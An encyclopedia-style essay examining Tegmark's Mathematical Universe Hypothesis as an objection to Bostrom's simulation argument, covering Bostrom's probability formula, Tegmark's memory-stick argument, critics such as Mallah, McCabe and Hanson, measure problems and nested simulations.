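# Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis as an Objection to the Simulation Hypothesis

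## Bostrom's simulation argument and Tegmark's hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation made by some civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that anyone who expects our descendants to run many simulations of people like us should take this claim very seriously. The physicist Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds that physical reality is a mathematical structure, and he infers that a computer would only have to describe a universe, not run it. The dispute is about how this affects Bostrom's argument, which depends on counting the people inside simulations that somebody runs.

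### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, starts from a forecast. If computing power keeps growing, some later civilization could simulate the whole mental history of its forebears, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom calls such a program an ancestor-simulation. A civilization that can run one has reached what he calls the "posthuman" stage, or technological maturity, meaning that it has most of the technology that known physical laws allow. He argues that at least one of the following is true:

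1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to reach maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations have any interest in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, in which case we almost certainly do too.

Bostrom's argument assumes substrate-independence, the view in the philosophy of mind that minds can run on any suitable hardware, silicon as well as neurons. Without this assumption, the simulations might contain no people to count. Bostrom needs only a fairly modest version, that a computer would produce conscious experience if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for example synapse by synapse. He does not need this to be a necessary truth, nor does he need the stronger claim that any program that behaves like a human is conscious. He takes the assumption as given but admits that some philosophers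 dispute it.

He also needs the number of simulations to be large, and for this he relies on estimates about hardware. On the figures he uses, a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each on average, and he estimates that simulating all of their minds would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His inputs multiply out to about ten times that, but even much larger errors would not affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers can already sketch, might perform 10^42 operations per second. On Bostrom's figures, it could simulate all of human mental history using a millionth of its capacity for one second.

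Simulating brains takes most of this computing power because the simulators can omit or simplify nearly everything else. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress distant galaxies, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when somebody uses one. Bostrom repeats the point in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), in reply to critics who assume a simulation would have to cover the entire universe in full detail.

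The core of the argument is a short formula. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach maturity, N the average number of ancestor-simulations that a mature civilization runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilization before it matures. For each real history there are then, on average, f_P·N simulated ones, and each of these also contains H people. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

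f_sim = f_P·N·H / (f_P·N·H + H) = f_P·N / (f_P·N + 1)

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred matures, so f_P = 0.01, and that each of those runs a million ancestor-simulations, so N = 1,000,000. Then f_P·N is 10,000, and f_sim is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Only about one person in ten thousand lives outside a simulation, even though 99% of civilizations run no simulations. With the same N, f_P would have to drop to one in a million for the simulated and unsimulated populations to be equal.

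Low interest could also keep the number of simulations down. Bostrom therefore writes N as f_I·N_I, where f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations interested in running ancestor-simulations and N_I is the average number that the interested ones run. N_I is enormous according to the hardware estimates, so either f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to 1. These are the three alternatives listed above.

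Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) showed in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that cancelling H depends on an unstated assumption. Ancestor-simulations copy only the histories of civilizations that matured. If those civilizations had very small populations before maturity, and the ones that failed had very large populations, most people could live unsimulated lives even in a world full of simulations. Either of two repairs preserves the three-way conclusion. The first is to assume that the two average populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and a limit of a million is enough. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need more than 100 million billion each to break the argument. At a steady world population of 20 billion, that would take some 100 million years. The second is to count only people whose place in history resembles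 ours, for instance by how close their birth falls to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. A civilization that lasts for millions of years before dying out has no more of these people than any other.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to what any one person should believe. If you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing you know suggests that your own experiences are more or less likely than theirs to be simulated, then your credence that you live in a simulation should be x. He compares this to a genetic sequence in "junk DNA" that has no visible effects. If 30% of the population carry the sequence, someone who has never taken a gene test should give a 30% probability to carrying it. This holds even though the carriers have different lives and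 minds, because none of those differences is known to correlate with the sequence.

The principle applies only to uncertainty about which observer you are, so it does not justify spreading belief evenly over hypotheses whenever evidence is scarce. Bostrom adds that if almost everyone is in a simulation and everyone bets that they are, almost everyone wins.

Bostrom defends the three-way disjunction without asserting its last member, that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he recommended spreading one's credence roughly evenly over the alternatives. In the FAQ, he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to put a number on it, and he points out that one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Someone could do this by believing that civilizations tend to destroy themselves, or that mature ones find better things to do. The argument does rule out believing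 both that our descendants will probably run huge numbers of ancestor-simulations and that we are not in one. An objection to the simulation hypothesis is therefore not necessarily an objection to the simulation argument.

Bostrom also separates his argument from the old sceptical puzzle about whether you might be a brain in a vat, which begins with doubt and asks for a reason to give it up. He begins by trusting what we have learned about the world from physics and engineering, and argues that this gives us reason to accept the disjunction.

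### From external reality to mathematics

In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) starts with what he calls the External Reality Hypothesis, the claim that a physical reality exists completely independently of human beings. He expects most physicists to agree, but notes that solipsists reject it and that some followers of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics may also reject it, on the grounds that there is no reality without observation.

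Tegmark argues that if reality is independent of us, a complete description of it cannot depend on concepts that only humans have. Aliens or future supercomputers that lacked our notions of "particle" or "observation" would have to be able to understand it. He calls such human notions "baggage". Physics theories in textbooks contain both equations and baggage, the words that connect the equations to what people observe and intuitively understand. His extreme example is the Norse myth in which the trunk of a giant tree supports the Earth. As it stands, this account is all baggage because it defines neither "tree" nor "Earth".

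Some baggage is plainly optional, as Tegmark (2014) illustrates with the flight of a basketball in *Is the Universe Made of Math?*, an excerpt from his book *Our Mathematical Universe*. One could describe the flight by reporting the path of every quark and electron in the ball, without ever mentioning a ball. This would take longer than the age of the universe, so people say "ball" for convenience, though the word adds no further facts.

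What would be left of a description with all the baggage gone? There would be entities with no properties of their own and the relations between them, and any names for the entities would be mere labels. Tegmark observes that this is what modern logicians mean by a mathematical structure. His main example is a very small one, the group with two elements, which he writes in three notations:

| Numbers | Letters | Words |
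|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e | Even and even make even |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a | Even and odd make odd |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a | Odd and even make odd |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e | Odd and odd make even |

The columns contain the same information if "0", "e" and "even" are names for one element and "1", "a" and "odd" are names for the other. The structure is whatever stays the same when the notation changes. Tegmark also gives it a numerical code, 11220000110, which does not refer to numbers, letters or oddness as people understand them. In order, the digits specify one set, one relation, two elements in the set, two arguments for the relation, the set that each argument and the result come from (three zeros), and the four results 0, 1, 1, 0.

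Tegmark then derives the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis (MUH) in two steps. The External Reality Hypothesis implies that a complete theory of everything has no baggage, and anything that has a complete description without baggage is a mathematical structure. Physical reality is therefore a mathematical structure.

Tegmark claims that the universe is a mathematical structure, whereas most physicists would say only that mathematics describes it. His argument rests on the definition of a structure. If the elements of two structures correspond one to one in a way that preserves every relation, they are the same structure with different labels. A universe that matched a mathematical structure in this way would therefore be that structure. Tegmark argues that any further quality of the universe, one that no abstract description captures, would have no observable effects. Critics dispute the inference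 from matching to identity. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), for example, accepts that the physical world instantiates a mathematical structure but denies that it is one.

Tegmark offers some support for the MUH that does not depend on the derivation. The physicist Eugene Wigner wrote in the 1960s that the usefulness of mathematics in natural science borders on the mysterious and has no rational explanation. If the MUH is true, mathematics is useful because physicists who find mathematical laws are uncovering parts of a mathematical object. The hypothesis also predicts that physicists will keep finding new mathematical regularities, as they have since Galileo.

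### The bird, the frog and the other universes

A mathematical structure does not change, but the world seems to. Tegmark reconciles the two by distinguishing the outside view of a mathematician who studies the whole structure, like a bird above a landscape, from the inside view of an observer who is part of it, like a frog living in that landscape. If history were a film, the structure would correspond to the whole recording rather than a single frame.

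He illustrates this with a toy universe of point particles that obey Newton's law of gravitation. A particle that the frog sees moving at constant speed looks to the bird like a straight strand of uncooked spaghetti in four-dimensional spacetime. Two particles orbiting each other look like two strands twisted into a double helix. The bird sees the frog's laws of motion as facts about the shapes of these strands.

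Tegmark describes the frog itself as a thick bundle of pasta strands, tangled in such a complex way that the particles they represent store and process information. At each position along the bundle, this processing gives rise to a moment of awareness. The frog experiences the series of these moments as the passage of time, but in the bird's view time does not pass. Physicists would still have to derive the frog's view from the bird's, and Tegmark considers this one of the most important open questions in theoretical physics.

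The MUH also has consequences for what else exists. Tegmark sorts proposed parallel universes into four levels. Level I consists of regions of space so distant that their light has not reached us. Level II consists of regions where the same fundamental laws produce different physical constants or different kinds of particle, and Level III consists of the branches of the quantum-mechanical wave function. These three levels all belong to a single mathematical structure. Level IV consists of all mathematical structures, most of which have quite different fundamental laws.

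Tegmark's case for Level IV starts from the physicist John Wheeler's question of why these particular equations, and not others, govern our universe. If only some mathematical structures existed physically, there would be a fundamental, unexplained division between them and the rest. The MUH rules out this division because it holds that our universe is only a mathematical structure, with no extra ingredient of physical reality that other structures could lack. A mathematical structure is not created and has no location; it just exists. Tegmark concludes that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same thing, and he describes the Level IV multiverse as "not optional" for anyone who accepts the MUH. Stephen Hawking had asked what breathes fire into the equations and makes a universe for them to describe. In *Shut up and calculate*, a short version of the argument for general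 readers, Tegmark (2007) answers that no fire is needed because the structure already is the universe.

Tegmark argues that a totality this large is simpler than any typical part of it. Writing out one long, random-looking integer takes many digits, while a program that lists all the integers takes a few lines. Similarly, a full description of our observable universe, down to the position of every star and grain of sand, might take 10^100 bits. If the theory of everything fits in a book, it cannot hold that much information, so it must describe a collection of universes. The remaining bits only record which one we inhabit, like a very long telephone number.

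Level IV does not contain everything that people can imagine. A story counts as a structure only if somebody could specify all its relations without baggage, and most stories lose nearly all their content when described this way. Tegmark's example is the sentence "God created Adam and Eve", which reduces to three elements and a relation that links the first to each of the other two. Few of his colleagues accept Level IV, and he called it "extremely unpopular" in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. If Tegmark is right, any structure that contains self-aware observers is physically real to them, just as our world is to us, and nobody has to build or run it.

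## Tegmark's argument that a universe need only be described

Near the end of his 2007 paper, Tegmark turns to the idea that we live in a simulation. He thinks that much of the literature on it contains a mistake about time. Writers assume that a simulating computer has to work through the history of the simulated world moment by moment, with each step of the program producing the next instant for the people inside. Tegmark argues that if the universe is a mathematical structure, the computer only has to specify that structure, and it could do this without computing the history at all. The argument has six steps:

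1. Time inside a simulated world is independent of time on the computer. If the machine ran at half the speed, the inhabitants would notice nothing.
2. A universe can be viewed as a four-dimensional spacetime that does not change, as well as a three-dimensional space where things happen.
3. The computer could therefore store the whole four-dimensional history and compute nothing.
4. The type of computer, the data format and the method of compression should make no difference to how real the inhabitants feel.
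5. Physical laws compress the data so well that quite a short program might specify our universe. The description would probably fit on a memory stick.
6. It seems absurd that the existence of this memory stick should decide whether the universe it describes is real.

Tegmark suggests that people equate the computer's time with time in the simulated universe because both form a sequence in which the present state determines the next one. He calls this picture of physics outdated. In general relativity, the whole universe usually has no single natural time variable, so the computer's clock has nothing to correspond to.

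The second step is more controversial. In *Life Is a Braid in Spacetime*, an article drawn from his 2014 book, Tegmark argues that the future is as real as the past, but he reports that physicists he respects disagree. Brian Greene is uneasy about giving up the idea that change is fundamental, and Lee Smolin argues that time may be the only thing that is real. If Smolin is right, a stored history leaves out the most important feature of a world, and the argument fails at this step.

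Parts of the argument are older than the 2007 paper. Tegmark wrote in 1998 that a computer could simply store all the four-dimensional data, and the physicist Frank Tipler had claimed a few years earlier that a program corresponding to our universe would not need a computer to run it. The memory stick example comes from the 2007 paper. Tegmark restated the argument in 2014 in the section "Are We Living in a Simulation?" in chapter 12 of *Our Mathematical Universe*. The excerpt on the quotation website Quotewise follows the paper almost word for word from the independence of the two kinds of time to the compression of the data. In it, Tegmark replaces a few technical phrases with plainer ones and credits Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City* with the point about the computer's speed.

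### A toy universe

A very small universe of five cells in a ring, each containing a 0 or a 1, illustrates the first four steps. Its law of nature is that each new cell is the XOR of its two neighbours in the row before, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first and fifth cells are neighbours because the cells form a ring.

| Time | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 |
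| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 |

Suppose one computer calculates a row every second. A second computer takes a thousand years to calculate each row and breaks down between rows. A third has the finished table in its memory and calculates nothing. In all three cases, every cell is the XOR of its neighbours in the row above, and the first four rows contain one, two, two and four 1s. It is impossible to tell from the pattern of cells which computer holds it.

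In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) makes the same point about a simulated person. The relationships inside the simulation would be the same even if the program ran slowly or intermittently, and regardless of whether the data were charges on chips or marks on a tape.

The table takes 20 bits, but its five-digit first row and the XOR rule contain the same information and also determine every later row. The row after 11011 is 01010 again, so the last three rows repeat forever. Anyone who has noticed this loop can say that the row at time 1,000 is 01010 without working out the hundreds of rows before it.

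However, compression changes what the computer stores. The third computer has a copy of every row, while a computer that stores only the first row and the rule has just enough to derive the others. Tegmark moves from a complete recording to a compressed description on the grounds that the format is irrelevant, but this is a much larger step than converting binary numbers to decimal. Someone might accept that a full recording of a life contains that life and still deny that a formula does.

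It is hard to say how much of a simulation must be run. The computer scientist John Regehr illustrates this in *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, a blog post that takes its title from Tegmark's paper. He starts with an ordinary simulation of the Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can support any computation. A compiler might save work by skipping the empty parts of the grid, and it is hard to see how anyone living in the grid could feel the difference. An algorithm called Hashlife skips more. It stores how blocks of cells develop and moves them many steps ahead without computing the steps in between, so different parts of the grid can be at different times. Some simulated universes provably run down to a known final state, so a program could skip from the beginning straight to the end.

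Regehr thinks the last case differs from Hashlife only in degree. He compares the series to the sorites paradox, in which no single added grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. He prefers Tegmark's answer, that all these worlds exist anyway and a simulation only lets us see them. But the series could equally well persuade someone that Hashlife already leaves out something the inhabitants need. One reader replied to Regehr that Hashlife does not really simulate Life, because it skips steps.

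### The memory stick

Tegmark expects the program to be short because our universe may have had a very simple beginning. Some initial states that physicists have proposed, such as the Hartle-Hawking wave function, are simple enough to define in a brief paper. The program would then need only such a state, the equations and a method for solving them.

Such a program would produce all the branches of the quantum wave function (the Level III multiverse), not just the history we observe. The description is short because it does not pick out any one branch.

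He then asks whether a simulated universe exists "more" if somebody runs it. In his view, it already exists. A digital computer's memory is a long string of bits, which can be read as one large integer n. A program is a function f that turns each memory state into the next, so running it produces the sequence n, f(n), f(f(n)) and so on. This sequence is a mathematical structure, so it belongs to the Level IV multiverse whether or not anyone builds the computer. If the computer need only hold a description of the universe, no program has to run, and the question becomes whether storing that description on a small device can make the universe real.

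Tegmark finds this absurd. He adds that some parts of the multiverse described on the stick would contain an identical stick, so if a stick were needed, the described multiverse would supply its own. There would be no puzzle about which came first, because creation happens within spacetimes, which are not themselves created.

Tegmark says that the short program "calls into question" whether running a simulation makes a difference to what exists, but he does not claim to prove that it makes none. He connects the question to the unsolved problem of how to weight observers in an infinite multiverse. Running the simulation might still affect those weights.

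If the memory stick makes no difference, the universe it describes is either real without the stick or not real even with it. Under the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, the first is true. A reader who rejects the hypothesis can choose the second and argue that the absurd result shows why a description cannot replace a running computer. The memory stick example is therefore best read as a consequence of Tegmark's view, since it gives little independent reason to adopt it.

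### Can a record contain minds?

Many philosophers of mind would object to the claim that storing a history is enough. On David Chalmers's 1990s account, a physical system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. For each state the program could be in, including states it never enters, a system in the corresponding physical state must reliably move to the corresponding next state.

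The table of the toy universe fails this test. Changing the middle cell at time 2 turns 10001 into 10101, and a computer running the XOR rule then produces 10001 as the next row. In the stored table the next row is still 11011, because the earlier rows never produced the later ones.

Jacques Mallah raised this objection in a mailing-list post, *Re: Devil's advocate against Max Tegmark's hypothesis* (1999). He argues that neither a structure with all its variables explicitly specified nor a string of bits implements a computation. Computationalists, as he uses the word, believe that computation is sufficient for consciousness and that computation requires the right causal relationships, so for them a recording of a universe would contain no conscious beings.

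A structuralist can reply that the same is true of our universe. In the four-dimensional view, no moment produces the next. There are only brain states at different points in spacetime, related in a lawful pattern. If that is all causation amounts to in our case, an accurate record preserves it, so the critic has to say what our spacetime contains that the record lacks.

The obvious answer is the laws. A table of four rows fits the XOR rule, but it also fits other rules that would treat 10101 differently, so the table alone does not settle what would have followed a different row. Tegmark can deal with this, because he defines a complete description of a structure as one that specifies the relations between its elements. He says that the relevant computations define a universe by evaluating these relations, whereas in the simulation hypothesis they evolve it in time. If the XOR rule is part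 of the description, there is a fact about what follows 10101 even if nobody works it out.

This reply implies that storing all the four-dimensional data is not always enough, because the data would have to come with the laws. The compressed description on the memory stick meets this requirement better than the full recording, since it consists mostly of laws. The reply will not persuade critics who require actual physical causes, because an unread program causes nothing that resembles a thought.

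Mallah agrees with Tegmark that all mathematical structures exist, and he counts a running Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, among them. He says that it is "qualitatively different" from a structure that lists the state of each memory unit at each time. On this view, nobody has to build a computer for simulated minds to exist, but a list of states cannot contain them. Mallah's objection refutes the third step of Tegmark's argument but not its conclusion.

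The toy universe is easy to predict because it falls into a loop, but for many systems nobody knows how to find a late state without computing the earlier ones. Anyone who wanted a recording of a complicated world would probably have to run it first. In *Our Mathematical Universe by Max Tegmark* (2014), a blog post about the book, Deniz Yuret imagines saving a simulated history on a DVD and putting it on a shelf. If running a simulation creates minds, those minds would have lived while the computer was producing the data, and the DVD could then record their lives without creating any more.

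### McCabe's objection to digital simulation

Gordon McCabe (2018) argues in *Universe creation on a computer* that a digital simulation never realises the system it simulates, an objection that applies to running computers too. Tegmark mentioned an earlier version of the argument in a sentence in 2007 but did not answer it.

McCabe compares several ways one thing can represent another. A wind-tunnel model represents a racing car because the two have the same shape. A brain state represents an object in front of the eyes because light and nerves connect them. A light switch that is on can represent the number 1, but only because somebody has decided that it does, and someone else could decide that it means 0 or the colour black. McCabe thinks the bytes in a digital computer are like the switch, because they stand for numbers only under an interpretation, as the numbers do for air pressures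 or particle positions. Without the interpretation, a simulated tornado is only an electrical process in some circuits and has nothing in common with a tornado.

If this is right, there are no people in digital simulations. Bostrom's assumption that a computer could reproduce the structure of a brain's processes would be false, and so would Tegmark's claim that the inhabitants of a stored universe would feel as real as those of a running one. McCabe leaves open whether an analog computer, whose physical quantities vary in the same pattern as those of the simulated system, might reproduce that structure.

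A structuralist can easily answer part of the objection. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the toy universe changes the rows to 11011, 10101, 01110 and 00100, and the law now makes a cell 1 if its neighbours match. This changes only the labels, not the relations, so by Tegmark's definition the structure is the same, and it does not matter which position of the switch somebody calls 1.

McCabe anticipates an appeal to structure and replies that no objective labelling gives a digital computer's states the structure of the thing they represent. A logical 1 covers a range of voltages, for example, so two runs of the same program never go through exactly the same physical states. Chalmers's account helps the defender of simulation respond. Once the code is fixed, the machine's transitions match those of the simulated system from any starting state, and this is a fact about how the machine works, regardless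 of what anyone thinks. The variation in voltage seems harmless, since different arrangements of air molecules can also make up the same tornado.

No such defence works for a memory stick, because nothing happens on it and so there are no transitions to show which code is right. Someone free to choose any code could read the marks on it, or a heap of dust, as the history of almost any world. *Permutation City* explores this possibility under the name of the Dust Theory. Egan explains in his notes on the novel that he doubts the theory because, if every arrangement of dust that contained observers were realised, arrangements where those observers saw chaos around them would outnumber the lawful ones by billions to one. The format of the data can be irrelevant only within limits, because when a code is as complicated as the universe it decodes, the description of that universe comes from the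 code and not from the data.

Tegmark's best response is to concede the point about the stick. It would then identify a universe as a catalogue number identifies a book, without containing what it identifies. McCabe's argument does not address this position, because he sets aside the idea that physical objects are mathematical objects, which he calls fascinating, and considers only universes that run on computers. If he is right, Bostrom's simulations contain no people, but his argument does not rule out people in the structures of Tegmark's multiverse. After the concession, however, Tegmark can no longer use the feelings of people inside a stored simulation to make his view plausible, because the claim that those people exist already assumes the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis.

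McCabe also raises the narrower difficulty that digital memory can hold only discrete data, while general relativity treats spacetime as continuous. A computer could store our universe exactly only if spacetime is discrete or has some other finite description, and Tegmark's separate Computable Universe Hypothesis is meant to guarantee the latter.

### Simulations that cover only part of a world

Tegmark's example is a complete universe with simple laws, which develops without interference. Bostrom's ancestor-simulations differ from it in almost every respect. In his FAQ, Bostrom suggests that the simulators might use AI to invent plausible sensory impressions from a crude model of each person's surroundings. If someone noticed a flaw, the simulators could edit that person's brain or rerun the simulation from a saved point. Bostrom thinks we are unlikely to be in a fully detailed simulation,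 even if one is possible, because the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones.

Some of Tegmark's argument also applies to a patchy simulation. Such a simulation is still a sequence of memory states, so someone could store the complete log, and the computer's speed would still make no difference to the people inside. But the log would not describe a four-dimensional spacetime like ours, because it would contain no data about anything the simulators had left out.

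Returning to a saved point also causes a problem, because the computer then simulates the same afternoon twice. Regehr discusses Time Warp, a real technique of this type in which processors run ahead of one another and undo their work if a late message contradicts it. He asks whether a painful injury that the program later undoes was a real experience. Anyone storing "the whole history" would have to decide whether to include the discarded afternoon.

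Intervention by the simulators most weakens the part of the argument that relies on a short program. Suppose the simulators of the toy universe change the middle cell at time 2. The first row and the XOR rule no longer determine what happens, so the description needs an extra line recording the change. A simulation with billions of invented details and edited memories would need many more. A much shorter description may exist, but it would probably specify the simulators' universe, with its own simple laws, and let the simulation arise within it from the simulators' actions.

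Tegmark could say that nobody has to run this larger universe either. But its description includes the simulators, so the simulated people in it would still live in a simulation on a computer that a civilization built, as the simulation hypothesis claims we do.

Tegmark's multiverse might also contain the simulated world on its own, with every intervention written into its laws as an unexplained exception. Regehr considers worlds like this, in which programmers occasionally insert something like a burning bush. He accepts that they would be as real as any other, but expects them to be less common than worlds with simpler laws if the multiverse somehow favours simplicity.

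## What the objections do to the probability that we are simulated

Bostrom derives the probability that we are simulated from a count of simulated and unsimulated people. Tegmark claims that running a simulation creates nobody, since the simulated people would exist anyway. That doesn't by itself justify leaving them out of the count, because in the Level IV multiverse everyone would exist anyway. Every child exists in some mathematical structure whatever its parents do, yet births still affect how many people live in Norway. The simulators' universe is also a structure, and it contains computers as well as brains. Anyone who counts the people with brains but not the people on the computers needs a reason for treating them differently.

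The claim that running a simulation adds nothing to what exists affects the probability that we are simulated only if it is combined with a measure. A measure is a rule that assigns weights to observers or universes so that probabilities make sense when there are infinitely many of them.

### Weighing the runs

A small extension of Bostrom's formula, which neither he nor Tegmark uses, shows how much depends on the weights. Give the people in one unsimulated history a weight of 1. Let w be the weight of each run of an ancestor-simulation, and let b be the weight of the same experiences in structures where nobody runs them. The share of the total that belongs to runs is then

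w·f_P·N / (1 + b + w·f_P·N)

With f_P·N = 10,000, as in the earlier example, the results are:

| w | b | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9999 | Bostrom's result |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.5 | A run counts for a ten-thousandth of an unsimulated history |
| 1 | 100,000,000 | about 0.0001 | Runs count fully, but structures that nobody runs swamp them |
| 0 | any value | 0 | Running adds no weight |

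If w is zero or b is enormous, mature civilizations could run millions of ancestor-simulations and we would still almost certainly live outside them. Bostrom's argument rules out this combination, so Tegmark's objection would then refute the argument as well as the simulation hypothesis.

Some of the people who contribute to b might live in a computation that no civilization built. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that the simulation hypothesis combines the claim that the universe is a computation with the claim that somebody created this computation for a purpose. Only the first claim would be true of these people's universe.

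Tegmark does not supply values for w and b. In his 2007 paper, he only tentatively suggests that a universe with a finite description of n bits would get a weight of 2^-n.

This rule may not help him. If the simulators live under the same laws as we seem to, their unsimulated ancestors and their simulations belong to one structure, so the weight of that structure cancels out when we compare them. Patchy simulations that nobody runs would add little to b, because their descriptions are so long. Bostrom's result could then hold almost unchanged.

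The outcome changes if the simulators' universe is more complicated than ours. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to describe than a universe where our experiences arise without simulators. The simpler universe then has about a million times the weight, so b is about 1,000,000, and the share that belongs to runs drops to about 1%. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. The length of a description also depends on its language, and Tegmark concedes that there is no obvious choice. A different language could easily add or remove 20 bits.

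The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic problem in 2014. Tegmark refuses to label one mathematical structure as the one that exists, because the label would be "baggage". Hanson replies that a measure over the structures is also an addition to the mathematical descriptions. He does see an advantage in the measure, because it leaves more places where you could have existed than a label on one structure does. He accepts the self-indication principle, on which your existence is evidence for theories that contain more such places.

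Hanson's charge is hard to answer. If the measure does not follow from the structures, we cannot derive w from the MUH. Tegmark could do without a measure, which would block Bostrom's conclusion, but then he could not say that we are probably outside a simulation either. He would also lose the ordinary predictions of physics in an infinite multiverse.

### Infinite worlds

Bostrom's original fraction also has no definite value in an infinite world. If infinitely many people live in simulations and infinitely many do not, one could list them with 10,000 simulated people after each unsimulated one, or alternate between the two. Both lists would include everyone, but they would give different fractions.

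Bostrom set this problem aside in 2003, but in his FAQ he proposes replacing headcounts with densities. The density is the value that the fraction of observations of the relevant kind inside a sphere approaches as the sphere grows without limit around some point. For people in simulations, the sphere is centred, in unsimulated base-level reality, on the computer that ultimately runs their simulation. Bostrom argues that cosmology needs some such rule anyway, because in a large enough universe somebody makes every possible observation, so a theory can be tested only by asking which observations are typical.

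The growing-sphere method could work in an infinite space like Tegmark's Level I, where everything has a location. It does not extend to Level IV, because no distance is defined between separate mathematical structures, so a sphere growing in one would never reach another.

At the debate, Tegmark said that physicists cannot calculate probabilities in the multiverse that endless cosmic inflation would produce, a difficulty known as the measure problem. He called it arguably the biggest embarrassment in fundamental physics and cosmology and blamed the assumption that space can stretch forever. The physicist Lisa Randall raised the same difficulty against Bostrom, saying that probabilities stop making sense when infinities appear. If both are right, the measure problem counts against confidently denying that we are simulated as much as against confidently asserting it.

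In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) says that the question of whether we are simulated has a trivial answer in the Level IV multiverse, because we are simulated in some universes and not in others. He kept this remark in his March 2026 revision. On this view, the question becomes how much weight each group of universes has.

Wolpert doubts that this new question has a clear meaning, because the universes might not form a set in the mathematical sense and no experiment could check a proposed probability. He also proves that the universes he considers, which are countably infinite, cannot all have equal probabilities, since the total would be either zero or infinite instead of 1. He reports another proof that a "fair coin" measure, the type Tegmark suggested, is impossible for a set of universes that meets certain natural restrictions.

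Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, presents a theory on which the number of runs does not matter. The theory uses an observer's present state to determine what that observer should expect to experience next. It implies that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, an observer that forms by a chance fluctuation with all its memories in place, no matter how many such brains exist. It also implies that shutting down a simulation would not generally end its inhabitants' lives. In contrast to Bostrom, *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) states that the number of physical or computational copies of an observer's state does not by itself determine the probability of what comes next.

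This is close to setting w at zero. But Tegmark would need his own argument for the same result, because he begins with a world that exists independently of observers, while Müller puts aside the question of what the world is like. Simulators could still make a difference on Müller's theory, because their interventions may cause the simulation to diverge from what its inhabitants should expect.

In *Against Self-Location* (2024), the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam argues that the fraction of people who are simulated does not determine how confident you should be that you are simulated. On her view, even if simulated people vastly outnumber the rest, it is equally permissible to be confident that you are simulated or that you are not. If she is right, Bostrom's argument establishes little even in a finite world where every run counts fully. But her view does not support the claim that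 we are outside a simulation.

### Simulations within simulations

Tegmark's second objection concerns the evidence for Bostrom's premises, so it does not depend on the MUH. Someone who thinks that mathematics merely describes the world could also raise it.

At the American Museum of Natural History debate, Tegmark asked the audience to suppose that Bostrom had convinced them that they live in a simulation. The physics they measure inside it would still imply that future computers could hold enormous numbers of minds, so the same reasoning should convince them that they are in a simulation within a simulation, then that there is a third level, and so on. Tegmark said that this made him suspect "something rotten at the core of this argument". According to Hanson, Tegmark makes the same objection in his 2014 book and calls the result a reductio ad absurdum.

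Tegmark says the problem is that the count depends on the laws of physics in what he calls the basement universe, and we have no access to those laws. He compared us to the video-game character Mario, who could work out every rule of his world and still not know whether the game was running on a Mac or a Windows machine.

The regress is less damaging to the simulation hypothesis than this diagnosis is. Living three levels down would be strange but not contradictory. The regress becomes a problem if the levels never end, because then there is no answer to how deep we probably are.

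Hanson replies that computing probably uses limited resources in the base universe, which would limit how many further simulations a simulated civilization could run. Suppose the base computer can run a million histories, and the simulators let the civilizations inside use 1% of its capacity for their own simulations. Then at most 990,000 histories are one level down and 10,000 are two levels down, so a simulated person is 99 times as likely to be one level down as two. Nested simulations do not increase the total simulated population, because they all use the base computer's capacity.

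This stops the regress, but it means accepting part of Tegmark's objection. The people one level down may see physics that seems to allow a million simulations, even though their simulators will allow very few. They would then be wrong to repeat Bostrom's argument using their own estimate of N. Hanson also has to assume something about base-level physics, though only that computation requires resources.

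Bostrom accepts a similar limit. In his FAQ he suggests that simulators could prevent a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, or end the civilization soon after it started to do so. Unless the base universe allows infinite computation, most civilizations would then be "leaf nodes", which live in a simulation but never run one.

Sean Carroll argues in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016) that each level of simulation has a lower resolution than the one above, so there must be a bottom level that cannot simulate realistic civilizations. If most people live at the bottom, we should expect to live there too, and our descendants will never run ancestor-simulations. This contradicts the simulation argument's starting assumption that they could.

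Bostrom can avoid a contradiction by treating that supposition as a claim about unsimulated civilizations. If we are unsimulated, we can infer from our physics what our descendants could do, and if we are simulated, it does not matter that they will fail.

### Evidence about the simulators' world

Bostrom uses the same two cases to answer the charge that the argument undermines its own evidence. If we are in a simulation, he says, the underlying reality permits simulations and the third alternative is true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and the original reasoning applies. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives holds.

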